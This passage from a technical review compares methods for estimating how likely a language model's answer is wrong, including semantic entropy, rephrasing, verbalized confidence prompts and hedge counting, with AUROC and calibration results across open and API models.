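Hayes and colleagues suggest two causes. The model may repeat one wrong answer across all its samples, or the NLI model, which was trained on pairs of short sentences, may be unable to group answers several paragraphs long. Better grouping would fix the second problem, but if all ten answers contain the same error, no method of comparing them would reveal it.

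Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, provide the best evidence for repeated errors. For each wrong answer to a set of trivia and science questions, they drew 15 more samples at a temperature of 0.5 and called the error self-consistent if all 15 matched the original. In Qwen2.5 models from 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models from 1 to 70 billion, self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly with size, while other errors became much rarer. Comparing samples should therefore miss a larger share of the mistakes that larger models make.

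On four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, semantic entropy had AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92 for errors that varied across repeated answers, but only between 0.36 and 0.54 for self-consistent errors. The low scores follow largely from the definition of self-consistent errors, since 16 matching answers have almost no entropy. The combined AUROC depends on the mix of the two kinds. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, the two scores were 0.92 and 0.52, so the combined AUROC would be about 0.82 if a quarter of the errors were self-consistent and about 0.62 if three quarters were, although the method would be no worse at detecting either kind.

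Tan and colleagues also found that P(True) detected self-consistent errors better than semantic entropy did in seven of eight comparisons. Models rarely shared these errors, which is one reason to consult a second model. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Current Claude models require a temperature of 1, at which some self-consistent errors would probably start to vary between samples.

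NLI models can also fail to group answers that agree. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, tested them on 1,000 pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length, such as "It is Paris." and a full sentence naming Paris as the capital of France. The average similarity was 0.29, where a perfect model would give 1. They then trained a different comparison model, which processes each answer together with its question, to place correct answers close together and wrong ones further away. It improved existing methods in 120 of 126 settings, and the best combination had a mean AUROC of 0.76, against 0.68 for the strongest existing method. Some of that gain may come from cues about correctness, since every matching pair in the training data contained two correct answers, though Hoche and colleagues maintain that the model also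 groups wrong answers that agree.

Grouping can fail even on trivial questions. In a log of programming problems, *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) describes samples that correctly named Canberra but added invented details about its history or region. The short answers didn't entail the longer ones, so the entropy reached its maximum despite near-unanimous agreement. Putting the question and answer into a template before the NLI check also inflated the entropy, even for almost identical answers. By contrast, *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports an audit in which NLI grouping was 94% accurate on short answers. Most of the mistakes came from putting wordy refusals with the same meaning into separate groups.

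For Llama-3.1-8B, failed grouping seems the more likely main cause. Tan and colleagues found that varying errors are most common in small models, and an 8-billion-parameter model that gets four in five hard questions wrong probably doesn't reach the same wrong result all ten times on most of them. The log-probability scores are also poor even though they involve no grouping, but this doesn't settle the matter, because averaging over a long chain of reasoning has its own problems. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, repeated errors are more plausible.

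Checking the entropies would be a useful first step, because the two explanations imply opposite values. If the model repeats itself and the NLI model classifies the repeated answers as equivalent, wrong answers should have entropies near 0 bits. If the NLI model can't match long answers, entropy should be close to 3.32 bits for nearly every question, whether the model was right or wrong.

A proper experiment would keep the same ten samples and change only how they are grouped. The researcher would extract the final answer from each sample and group these short answers by exact match, by numerical equality or with a language model as judge. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* adopted such extraction to fix the Canberra problem. If AUROC on the hard questions rose well above 0.5, the NLI model was at fault. If it stayed near 0.5 and most wrong answers had ten identical conclusions,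 the model was repeating its errors. Conclusions might also vary just as much when the model is right as when it's wrong, for instance because it is guessing on multiple-choice questions. Neither explanation would then hold, and agreement would be a weak signal of correctness. The test would need benchmarks on which each model gets more than three answers right, and it should include both a small model and a large one.

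### What happens as models grow

If larger models repeat a greater share of their mistakes across samples, comparing samples should be less effective at exposing their errors. Results for models up to about 70 billion parameters mostly show no such decline. Farquhar and colleagues report AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.81 for semantic entropy across models from 7 to 70 billion parameters, while P(True) seemed to improve with size.

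*Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs* (Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues, 2026) found the same contrast in twelve open models that answer questions about images. The table shows average AUROCs for the three methods that the paper compared by model size.

| Model size | P(True) | KLE, ten samples | Highest token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
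| 7 to 8 billion | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| 26 to 72 billion | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

In the largest models, P(True) did slightly better than sampling with less than a fifth of the computation, scoring 0.76 to 0.72 on long answers. Users of closed APIs miss this gain because they can't use P(True). They can still use sampling, which performed about as well as it did in smaller models. However, sampling may get worse with size in some newer models, though this doesn't show in the averages. In Qwen3-VL, one of the two newer model generations tested, the sampling method KLE fell from 0.73 at 2 billion parameters to 0.72 at 8 billion and 0.68 at 32 billion, while P(True) rose from 0.66 to 0.75.

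Seifi and colleagues also provide some evidence on grouping. They used a 7-billion-parameter language model to judge entailment, and semantic entropy scored 0.72 on their long answers, so length alone doesn't make the method fail. Their questions were much easier than the hard set, with 56% of the long answers correct. Semantic entropy worked less well on multiple choice, where ten samples typically formed only one or two groups, leaving many questions with the same score.

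Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, compared two sources of variation. They measured "decoding randomness" by asking the same question five times at a temperature of 0.7. They measured "input ambiguity" by having GPT-5-nano write five paraphrases of the question and taking the tested model's most likely answer to each. They computed semantic entropy over each set of five answers. On TriviaQA, repeated sampling predicted errors better for Llama 3 8B, with an AUROC of 0.731 against 0.705 for paraphrasing. For Gemma 3 27B, paraphrasing was clearly better, at 0.761 against 0.636.

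Across five Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, neither score rose or fell steadily. Sampling did better at 1 billion parameters, and paraphrasing at 12 and 27 billion. This fits the idea that a large model can assign high probability to an answer under one wording but not under another. "Input ambiguity" is a misleading name for this, though, because the question itself may be clear. One test question, for example, asks which Lloyd Webber musical opened in the United States on 10 December 1993. If the answers change with the wording, the more likely reason is that the model's knowledge is unreliable.

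The pattern did not extend to mathematics. On GSM8K, paraphrasing scored 0.334 and sampling 0.383 for Gemma 3 27B. Both are below chance, but the measurements look doubtful. Their ECEs of 0.92 and 0.86 mean that predicted and actual failure rates were nearly as far apart as possible. Either the uncertainty scores were high although few answers were wrong, which would suggest that answers were grouped incorrectly, or the grading marked nearly everything wrong. Taparia and colleagues also say in the main text that they judged correctness by word overlap, but in the appendix that they used two-way entailment.

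### Varying the question

Rephrasing the question might expose errors that a model repeats, and it requires only API access. In *Just rephrase it!*, Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024) tested four ways to rephrase: swapping in synonyms, restructuring the sentence, paraphrasing freely, and adding detail. They designed the method for closed models but ran these tests on three open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. The share of ten rephrasings that led to the same multiple-choice answer had a higher AUROC than the model's own logits in all nine combinations of model and benchmark.

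Some of this advantage probably comes from new mistakes that rephrasing introduces. Accuracy fell in eight of the nine cases, and for Mistral-7B on the ARC-Challenge science questions it dropped from 74% to 60% while AUROC rose from 0.741 to 0.847. If a clumsy rephrasing causes an error, the answers are likely to disagree, which makes the error easy to catch. Yang and colleagues also compared the logits with the best of the four rephrasing methods in each case, which favours rephrasing. A user can avoid the loss of accuracy by keeping the answer to the original question and using the answers to the rephrased questions only to score it. On current Claude models, the fixed temperature would also make the answers vary, so disagreement could come from the rephrasing or the temperature.

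Rewording a question might expose a confident error. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) selected questions that small open models answered correctly when asked directly, then asked them again in a different but harmless prompt. The models sometimes gave a wrong answer with high certainty. But these confident errors recurred across prompts more than other errors did, so a few paraphrases might all produce the same mistake.

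*Rethinking LLM Uncertainty* (Feng, Htut and colleagues, 2024) goes further than paraphrasing with a method called DiverseAgentEntropy. The model writes several questions that require the same fact as the original question, some of them approaching it from another angle. Five copies of the model, called agents, each start from a different question. They exchange questions and answers in pairs, and each can then change its answer to the original question. The score is the entropy of their final answers, with less weight for agents that changed their answers often. An agent's weight is proportional to R − r + 1, where R is the number of rounds and r is the number of rounds in which it changed its answer.

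Suppose that after three rounds, four agents answer Canberra and one answers Sydney. The Canberra agents changed their answers 0, 0, 1 and 1 times, and the Sydney agent changed twice. Their weights are 4, 4, 3, 3 and 2, so Canberra gets 14/16 of the total weight. The entropy is 0.54 bits, compared with 0.72 if all five agents had equal weight.

The table compares this method with semantic entropy from five samples. Feng and colleagues reached both models through an API.

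| AUROC | Claude 3 Sonnet, semantic entropy | Claude 3 Sonnet, five agents | Llama-3-70B, semantic entropy | Llama-3-70B, five agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, well-known subjects | 0.693 | 0.725 | 0.624 | 0.651 |
| PopQA, obscure subjects | 0.887 | 0.947 | 0.737 | 0.753 |
| FalseQA (false assumptions) | 0.753 | 0.802 | 0.673 | 0.673 |
| FreshQA | 0.694 | 0.836 | 0.632 | 0.697 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.568 | 0.624 | 0.545 | 0.592 |
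| All questions | 0.792 | 0.833 | 0.694 | 0.713 |

The agents did at least as well as semantic entropy on every question set, with the largest gain on FreshQA. TruthfulQA is a tougher test of whether the method handles repeated errors, because its questions tend to elicit popular misconceptions. Both methods did worst there, and the agents improved the score by only about 0.05. In a separate check of 50 questions that the model couldn't answer, the agents agreed on a wrong answer 10% of the time, ended at "I don't know" 54% of the time, and failed to agree in the remaining 36% of cases.

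The two methods also didn't use equal amounts of computation. With five agents and four rounds of discussion, the method can need about 25 answers, plus the requests that generate the questions, whereas semantic entropy used five samples. Feng and colleagues tested versions that need less computation and found that both varied questions and discussion mattered. Without discussion, Claude 3 Sonnet declined 34% of the questions, compared with 22% for the full method, and was less accurate on the ones it answered.

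These results don't show that varying the question works on hard reasoning problems. SPUQ, which alters the prompt, was the best sampling method Hayes and colleagues tested on Granite-4.1-30B and Devstral-2-24B, but its AUROCs were only 0.588 and 0.553. Feng and colleagues left long answers out of their tests, partly because it is hard to judge whether two long answers mean the same thing.

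## Can a model be asked how sure it is?

The easiest way to get a confidence score is to ask the target model for one. This verbalized confidence can be a number, such as "90%", or words, such as "almost certain". Either way, it is generated text and need not match the model's internal probabilities. Wang and Zhang warn that it may reflect a learned style of communication.

### What the prompts ask for

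The simplest method is to prompt the model for its best guess and the probability that the guess is correct. A model asked for the capital of Australia might wrongly answer "Sydney, 0.9".

In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues tested this prompt and a version in which the model picks a phrase from a list that runs from "almost certain" to "almost no chance". A researcher then converts the phrase to a number, based either on a survey of how people understand the phrase or on how often the model was right when it used that phrase. With the second method, if the model picks "almost certain" for Sydney and 70% of its "almost certain" answers are right, the score is 0.7.

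The same paper introduced TopK, which asks the model for k guesses with a probability for each and takes the most probable guess as the answer. The method draws on psychological research suggesting that people are less overconfident after they consider alternatives. With k = 2, the model might reply "Sydney 0.7, Canberra 0.5". These probabilities add up to 1.2, which is impossible if the country has only one capital, but the prompt doesn't rule it out.

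The verbalized probability distribution (VPD) does rule it out. Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, tell the model to list the possible answers and give them probabilities that add up to 1. On open-ended questions, the list must include "None of the above". The model might now reply "Sydney 0.50, Canberra 0.40, Melbourne 0.05, None of the above 0.05", which lowers the score for Sydney to 0.50.

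Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SteerConf*, ask the question five times, with instructions that range from "very cautious" to "very confident". The most cautious prompt tells the model to give low confidence to almost all its answers. The score is

c = μ · κ_ans · κ_conf, with κ_conf = 1 / (1 + σ/μ)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the five confidences, and κ_ans is the share of the five answers that agree with the most common one. Suppose the confidences are 0.4, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0, and the model answers Canberra under the most cautious prompt and Sydney under the others. Then μ is 0.80, κ_ans is 0.80 and κ_conf is 0.79, so c is 0.51.

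DiNCo, from *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025), has the model generate rival answers and give its confidence in each. If the model gives 0.9 for Sydney, 0.8 for Canberra and 0.3 for Melbourne, it accepts answers too readily. The simplest version of the idea divides 0.9 by the total of 2.0, which lowers Sydney's score to 0.45. DiNCo combines this kind of normalised confidence with agreement between repeated samples. The paper uses five rivals and five samples.

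### Early results on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Tian and colleagues found that stated confidence was usually better calibrated than the models' own probabilities. They couldn't read those probabilities on most closed models, so they estimated them by sampling ten answers and using the share that matched the most common answer. They were therefore comparing two black-box methods. The table shows GPT-4's results. AUC here is the area under a curve of accuracy against coverage. Unlike AUROC, it also rises when the model gets more questions right.

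| GPT-4 | Ten samples | One guess | Four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, ECE | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| SciQ, ECE | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| TruthfulQA, ECE | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |
| TriviaQA, AUC | 0.950 | 0.937 | 0.959 |
| SciQ, AUC | 0.820 | 0.843 | 0.815 |
| TruthfulQA, AUC | 0.462 | 0.622 | 0.619 |

Calibration improved on all three benchmarks, but AUC changed substantially only on TruthfulQA. A model is likely to repeat that benchmark's popular misconceptions in every sample, so asking the model how sure it is may help most on questions where sampling-based estimates are weakest.

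The benefit also varied by model. On TriviaQA, replacing ten samples with one stated guess raised AUC slightly for GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, but lowered it from 0.915 to 0.839 for Claude 1 and from 0.865 to 0.793 for the open Llama-2-70B-Chat. Reasoning before answering did not noticeably improve calibration.

*Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (Ni et al., 2024) found instead that, on a set of factual questions, probabilities matched correctness better than stated confidence did for every model tested. The two approaches perform more similarly on newer open models. In Wang and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average AUROC over five benchmarks was 0.618 for the probability of the answer's tokens, 0.641 for P(True), 0.644 for a single stated score and 0.680 for VPD. On Mistral-3.2-24B, however, P(True) did better than every verbalized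 method on two of three multiple-choice benchmarks.

In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested a range of prompts and ways to combine repeated answers. Wang and colleagues cite this work as evidence that stated confidence tends to be too high and often depends on model size. Zhou and colleagues followed the same evaluation protocol and found that stated confidence was also poor at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. On an object-counting test, GPT-3.5 gave 100% confidence to answers that were right only half the time. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.520 on GSM8K, 0.505 on questions about dates and 0.504 on object counting, though it reached 0.841 on business ethics. A model that gave nearly every answer the same high confidence would score close to 0.5, because tied answers can't be ranked.

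### Do the more elaborate prompts help?

Wang and colleagues compared three of the prompts on the same five benchmarks, three multiple-choice and two open-ended. All three prompts told the model to reason first. Each cell in the table gives AUROC and then ECE, averaged over the five benchmarks.

| Model | Single score | Two guesses | Distribution (VPD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.653 / 0.507 | 0.649 / 0.464 | 0.674 / 0.254 |
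| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.698 / 0.258 | 0.693 / 0.214 | 0.732 / 0.123 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.660 / 0.268 | 0.722 / 0.181 | 0.743 / 0.122 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.760 / 0.154 | 0.768 / 0.143 | 0.778 / 0.104 |

VPD did best on all four models, so its advantage carries over from a small open model to closed ones. It mainly improves calibration. It raises AUROC by 0.083 on GPT-4.1 but by only about 0.02 on Qwen3-4B and GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini reasons at length by default, and a single score already works fairly well on it.

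Asking a model for confidences that sum to one gives different results from rescaling them afterwards. When Wang and colleagues dropped that requirement and instead divided GPT-4.1's confidences by their sum, ECE on multiple choice improved from 0.136 to 0.109, but AUROC on open-ended questions fell from 0.718 to 0.674. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, VPD lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 73% to 67% and its AUROC from 0.741 to 0.653. Wang and colleagues suggest that VPD suits such problems less well because a step-by-step calculation leads to one result and leaves the model with few plausible alternatives to list.

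SteerConf raised GPT-4's average AUROC from 0.655 to 0.811 when the model reasoned first, but it used five requests to the baseline's one. Compared with five ordinary samples, its lead was small on GPT-3.5 (0.754 to 0.730) and larger on the open LLaMA 3 70B (0.745 to 0.652). Its unusual rule for choosing the final answer also cut GPT-3.5's accuracy from 64.9% to 61.4%. Taking the most common answer instead raised accuracy to 66.8% and lowered AUROC from 0.751 to 0.721. Most users would probably prefer the higher accuracy.

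On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, DiNCo achieved an AUROC of 0.786 with GPT-4.1, compared with 0.729 for normalised confidence alone. A baseline built from token probabilities ranked answers slightly better, at 0.800, but was less well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.263 compared with DiNCo's 0.089. The paper reports a black-box version of DiNCo separately, so the 0.786 result probably relies on token probabilities too.

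### Eighty models and three scores

Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) made the widest comparison in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*. They tested 80 open and closed models on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam. Those of known size ranged from 0.6 to 671 billion parameters. In one prompt, they asked each model for a short explanation, an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, and told it to hedge its wording if unsure.

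Each response had up to three scores. The first was the stated number. The second was the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities, where the API returned them. The third was Llama 4 Maverick's rating, from 0 to 1, of how certain the response's wording sounded with the stated number removed.

| Model | Weights | Accuracy | AUROC, stated number | AUROC, hedging | AUROC, token probability | ECE, stated number |
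|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Closed | 79% | 0.748 | 0.748 | 0.684 | 0.176 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Closed | 78% | 0.755 | 0.747 | – | 0.119 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Closed | 79% | 0.721 | 0.744 | 0.707 | 0.177 |
| Grok 3 (beta) | Closed | 77% | 0.790 | 0.774 | 0.703 | 0.081 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open | 85% | 0.776 | 0.741 | – | 0.055 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Open | 79% | 0.727 | 0.752 | 0.652 | 0.131 |
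| Llama 3.1 405B | Open | 72% | 0.712 | 0.729 | 0.615 | 0.165 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | Open | 88% | 0.778 | 0.762 | 0.761 | 0.025 |
| Mistral Small 24B | Open | 60% | 0.651 | 0.696 | 0.544 | 0.309 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Open | 25% | 0.526 | 0.763 | 0.570 | 0.663 |

Stated confidence works about as well on the strong closed models as on the strong open ones. It also ranked answers better than token probability did on every large model in the table that returned both. Users of those models would have lost little without log-probabilities, at least if they were averaging them over the whole response. The probability of the answer letter alone might have done better.

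Accuracy is a poor guide to calibration. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3 got between 77% and 79% of the questions right, but the ECE of their stated confidence ranged from 0.081 to 0.177. Tao and colleagues also describe the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B as well calibrated despite a moderate accuracy of 67%. This example is less convincing because their full results list its accuracy as 88%, among the highest of any model.

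The effect of size is clearer in the Qwen3 family because its models had similar training. These results do not use reasoning mode. The last row comes from a separate test that scored each answer by how many of ten further samples agreed with it.

| Qwen3 | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 25% | 40% | 53% | 59% | 63% | 70% |
| ECE, stated number | 0.663 | 0.499 | 0.370 | 0.320 | 0.266 | 0.228 |
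| AUROC, stated number | 0.526 | 0.584 | 0.691 | 0.712 | 0.704 | 0.689 |
| AUROC, hedging | 0.763 | 0.778 | 0.743 | 0.732 | 0.723 | 0.705 |
| AUROC, agreement | 0.628 | 0.698 | 0.735 | 0.734 | 0.768 | 0.817 |

As model size increases, stated confidence gets better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones up to 8 billion parameters and then levels off, while agreement between samples keeps improving. The calibration of stated confidence improves throughout, apparently because larger models are more accurate while average confidence stays near 90%. That average is inferred from accuracy and ECE, which add up to average confidence if a model is overconfident at every level of confidence. For these six models, the sum stays between 0.90 and 0.93.

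Reasoning mode also cut the ECE of Qwen3-8B's stated confidence, from 0.320 to 0.073, but probably because accuracy rose from 59% to 84% while average confidence stayed at about 0.91. Higher accuracy alone can't explain the rise in AUROC from 0.712 to 0.764.

Post-training, which turns a raw language model into an assistant, improved the stated number's AUROC and ECE in all six Qwen3 models for which Tao and colleagues report results before and after it. Token probabilities mostly became better at ranking, but their ECE got worse in all six, so Tao and colleagues' conclusion that post-training improves all three scores does not fully hold for token probabilities. Tian and colleagues had found a similar loss of calibration between the base and chat versions of Llama-2-70B.

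### Why hedging looked so good in small models

Averaged over all 80 models, the judge's rating of hedging had the best AUROC and ECE, beating the next-best score by roughly 10% on both. Tao and colleagues present it as the most promising of the three. But its AUROC was higher for Qwen3-0.6B, which answered a quarter of the questions correctly, than for GPT-4.1.

They attribute this to formatting. Small models often failed to follow the instructions or gave no indication of confidence, and the judge tended to rate such responses as uncertain. Many of these responses were also wrong, so the score separated right answers from wrong ones even though the models were no better at detecting their own errors.

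An example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a small model gets 250 of 1,000 questions right. It formats 400 of its responses badly, and only 20 of those are right. The judge ignores hedging and gives every badly formatted response 0.2 and every other response 0.9. Of the 187,500 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, 87,400 are in the correct order, 92,700 are tied and 7,400 are in the wrong order, which gives an AUROC of 0.71.

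This artefact probably explains much of hedging's overall lead. For 18 models that got more than 75% of the questions right, the average AUROC was 0.746 for the stated number and 0.744 for hedging. The advantage came from weaker models such as Mistral-7B-v0.1, where hedging scored 0.760 and the stated number 0.495. Hedging's advantage on small open models would therefore not transfer to a strong API model, which rarely gets the format wrong.

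Discarded responses add more uncertainty. Tao and colleagues dropped an average of 17% of responses because they couldn't extract an answer or a confidence score. For Qwen3-0.6B, they dropped as many as 5,000 of roughly 12,000. Reasoning models sometimes reached their output limit before answering. If that happened mostly on hard questions, the reported results make these models look more accurate and better calibrated than they are.

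### Reading doubt in the reasoning

A model that reasons before it answers may also show doubt along the way. Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, count two kinds of phrases in the reasoning text: hedges, such as "maybe" and "perhaps", and signs of checking, such as "let me verify". Their hedge-to-verify ratio is

HVR = h / (v + 1)

where h is the number of hedges and v the number of checking phrases. If the model hedges three times about Sydney and checks once, the ratio is 1.5. With two more checks and no more hedges, it drops to 0.75. The lists of phrases are specific to each model and come from 90 of its reasoning texts, with no need for graded answers. The full SELFDOUBT score puts the ratio (with its sign reversed) and the stated confidence on a common scale and adds them together.

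Pandey and colleagues tested four open models that returned their full reasoning and three API models that returned only summaries of it. The table shows AUROC, averaged over three multiple-choice benchmarks, for two of the open models and all three API models.

| Model | Stated number | HVR | SELFDOUBT | Reasoning length + stated number | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, full reasoning | 0.646 | 0.782 | 0.774 | 0.709 | 0.730 |
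| GPT-OSS-120B, full reasoning | 0.838 | 0.786 | 0.841 | 0.829 | 0.765 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, summary | 0.840 | 0.762 | 0.836 | 0.812 | 0.694 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, summary | 0.798 | 0.761 | 0.810 | 0.839 | 0.735 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, summary | 0.590 | 0.663 | 0.687 | 0.713 | 0.730 |

Counting hedges worked much better than asking Qwen3-4B how confident it was, but it added nothing useful to the confidence stated by GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-OSS-120B has open weights and full reasoning, so the difference seems to depend on how well a model states its confidence and very little on whether it is open. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an API model, stated its confidence poorly, and using ten samples worked best for it.

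Semantic entropy and stated confidence both looked weaker in Hayes and colleagues' tests, which suggests that both depend heavily on the questions.

A hedge count can mean something different when it comes from a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full text. Across all seven models, answers whose reasoning contained no hedges were right 96.1% of the time, and Pandey and colleagues propose accepting these automatically. Such answers made up 4% to 30% of the total for the models with full reasoning, but 53% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 51% for Grok 4.1 Fast, probably because summarising removes hedges. Claude's and Grok's hedge-free answers were still correct 98% and 95% of the time. Only seven of Gemini's 775 answers had summaries without hedges, and three of those seven were wrong.

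The phrase lists also have to fit the summaries. On Claude's MMLU-Pro answers, replacing the model-specific list with a generic one lowered the ratio's AUROC from 0.834 to 0.700. If a provider changes the model that writes its summaries, a user may need to rebuild the lists, even if the target model stays the same.

Newer Claude models return an empty reasoning field by default, which is even worse. An empty field contains no hedges, so a program that accepted every answer whose reasoning had no hedges would accept every answer with an empty field.

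## Does the method that ranks first on a small open model also rank first on an API model?

Someone choosing between these methods will probably start from a published ranking, and those rankings often come from tests on small models. Ou and colleagues, for example, based their overall ranking on four open models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. The two highest-ranked methods were both graph measures, the average dissimilarity between answers and the estimated number of distinct meanings. DeepSeek-V3, which they class as closed-source despite its open weights, does not count towards the ranking.

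Even on the small models, average dissimilarity, the overall winner, was not the best method in every case. On Qwen3-1.7B, it had an AUROC of 0.699 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.723 for BSDetector, which combines agreement between samples with the model's own assessment of its answer. On GSM8K, average dissimilarity scored 0.457, which is no better than chance.

### Four models, 24 methods

Wang and Zhang ran the most direct test of whether a ranking carries over to an API model. They tested 24 methods, all of which need only text, on four models. The open models were Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B and the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2. The only closed model was OpenAI's GPT-5-mini.

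Three of the four question sets call for written answers: TriviaQA, CoQA and HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts. The fourth, TruthfulQA, was multiple choice. The study used 50 questions from each set for tuning and 500 others for testing. Methods that compare repeated answers used five answers per question, sampled at a temperature of 1. GPT-5.1 graded the written answers against reference answers, and a program graded the multiple-choice answers by matching.

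Eleven methods are sampling-based. For each model, they all scored the same answer, which the model generated separately at a temperature of 0.1. The verbalized methods had two versions, one that used a single request and one that averaged the stated confidence over five requests.

The table shows AUROC averaged over the three sets of written answers, calculated from Wang and Zhang's figures for each set.

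| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SteerConf | **0.848** | **0.846** | 0.815 | 0.795 |
| VPD, five requests | 0.826 | 0.829 | **0.837** | 0.809 |
| TopK, five requests | 0.811 | 0.816 | 0.821 | **0.831** |
| VPD, one request | 0.765 | 0.750 | 0.754 | 0.817 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.801 | 0.789 | 0.791 | 0.750 |
| SPUQ | 0.767 | 0.792 | 0.775 | 0.769 |
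| Semantic entropy | 0.769 | 0.779 | 0.779 | 0.717 |

Different methods ranked first on Qwen3-4B and GPT-5-mini. SteerConf, which asks for confidence under cautious and confident instructions, ranked first on both Qwen3 models. VPD with five requests ranked first on DeepSeek-V3.2, and TopK with five requests ranked first on GPT-5-mini. The best-calibrated method was VPD with five requests on the Qwen3 models, SteerConf on DeepSeek-V3.2, and a single stated confidence on GPT-5-mini.

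SteerConf's AUROC fell most on TriviaQA, from 0.887 on Qwen3-4B and 0.882 on Qwen3-30B to 0.781 on DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.773 on GPT-5-mini. VPD with five requests reached 0.863 on GPT-5-mini. Most of SteerConf's drop was already present on DeepSeek-V3.2, whose weights are open, so a closed API is not needed to explain it. On HotpotQA, SteerConf stayed between 0.836 and 0.871 on all four models.

GPT-5-mini also does poorly with SteerConf because, Wang and Zhang think, it reacts too strongly to the most cautious prompt and becomes underconfident. On CoQA, its SteerConf answers were right 96% of the time, yet the ECE was 0.440. If confidence was too low throughout, it averaged only about 0.52. A user who set a confidence threshold on Qwen3-30B, where the ECE was 0.049, and applied it to GPT-5-mini would reject many correct answers.

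Someone who chose SteerConf from the Qwen3-4B column would still have had the sixth-best of 26 methods on GPT-5-mini, counting the one-request and five-request versions separately. Its average AUROC there was 0.036 below the best. With five requests, VPD and TopK both had higher average AUROCs than any of the eleven sampling-based methods on all four models. This comparison is slightly uneven because the verbalized methods choose their own final answers.

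### One stated confidence against five samples

The ranking changes more when the verbalized methods use only one request. On TriviaQA, every sampling-based method beat all four verbalized methods on Qwen3-4B, but on GPT-5-mini, three of the four verbalized methods beat every sampling-based method at about a fifth of the cost. The table gives each group's average AUROC, again calculated from Wang and Zhang's figures.

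| Questions and method group | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, one stated confidence | 0.730 | 0.691 | 0.749 | 0.798 |
| TriviaQA, five samples | 0.817 | 0.831 | 0.736 | 0.740 |
| HotpotQA, one stated confidence | 0.748 | 0.723 | 0.778 | 0.818 |
| HotpotQA, five samples | 0.767 | 0.800 | 0.810 | 0.776 |
| CoQA, one stated confidence | 0.737 | 0.680 | 0.656 | 0.706 |
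| CoQA, five samples | 0.751 | 0.731 | 0.795 | 0.722 |

On GPT-5-mini, stated confidence leads on two of the three question sets. On DeepSeek-V3.2, it leads only on TriviaQA, and only by a small margin. A user who relied on the Qwen3 results would have paid for repeated answers from GPT-5-mini and ended up with a worse ranking on TriviaQA and HotpotQA.

Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) found much the same contrast in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, which compared the confidence numbers that models stated with a sampling score based on semantic entropy. They also told models to hedge when unsure, and used a small trained model to convert the wording into a number. The table shows AUROC on SimpleQA, with a refusal to answer counted as zero confidence.

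| Model | Weights | Stated number | Hedging | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Open | 0.634 | 0.663 | 0.749 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Open | 0.560 | 0.573 | 0.731 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Open | 0.734 | 0.562 | 0.780 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Closed | 0.640 | 0.714 | 0.697 |
| GPT-5-nano | Closed | 0.842 | 0.797 | 0.674 |
| GPT-5-mini | Closed | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.726 |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 0.723 | 0.528 | – |
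| Claude Sonnet 4 | Closed | 0.492 | 0.818 | – |

Sampling beat stated confidence on all three open models in the table and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is closed. Stated confidence beat sampling on GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, so its advantage seems specific to OpenAI's small GPT-5 models. Even on those models, it depends on the questions. For GPT-5-mini, stated confidence led by 0.739 to 0.708 on NQ-Open, but sampling led by 0.808 to 0.791 on PopQA.

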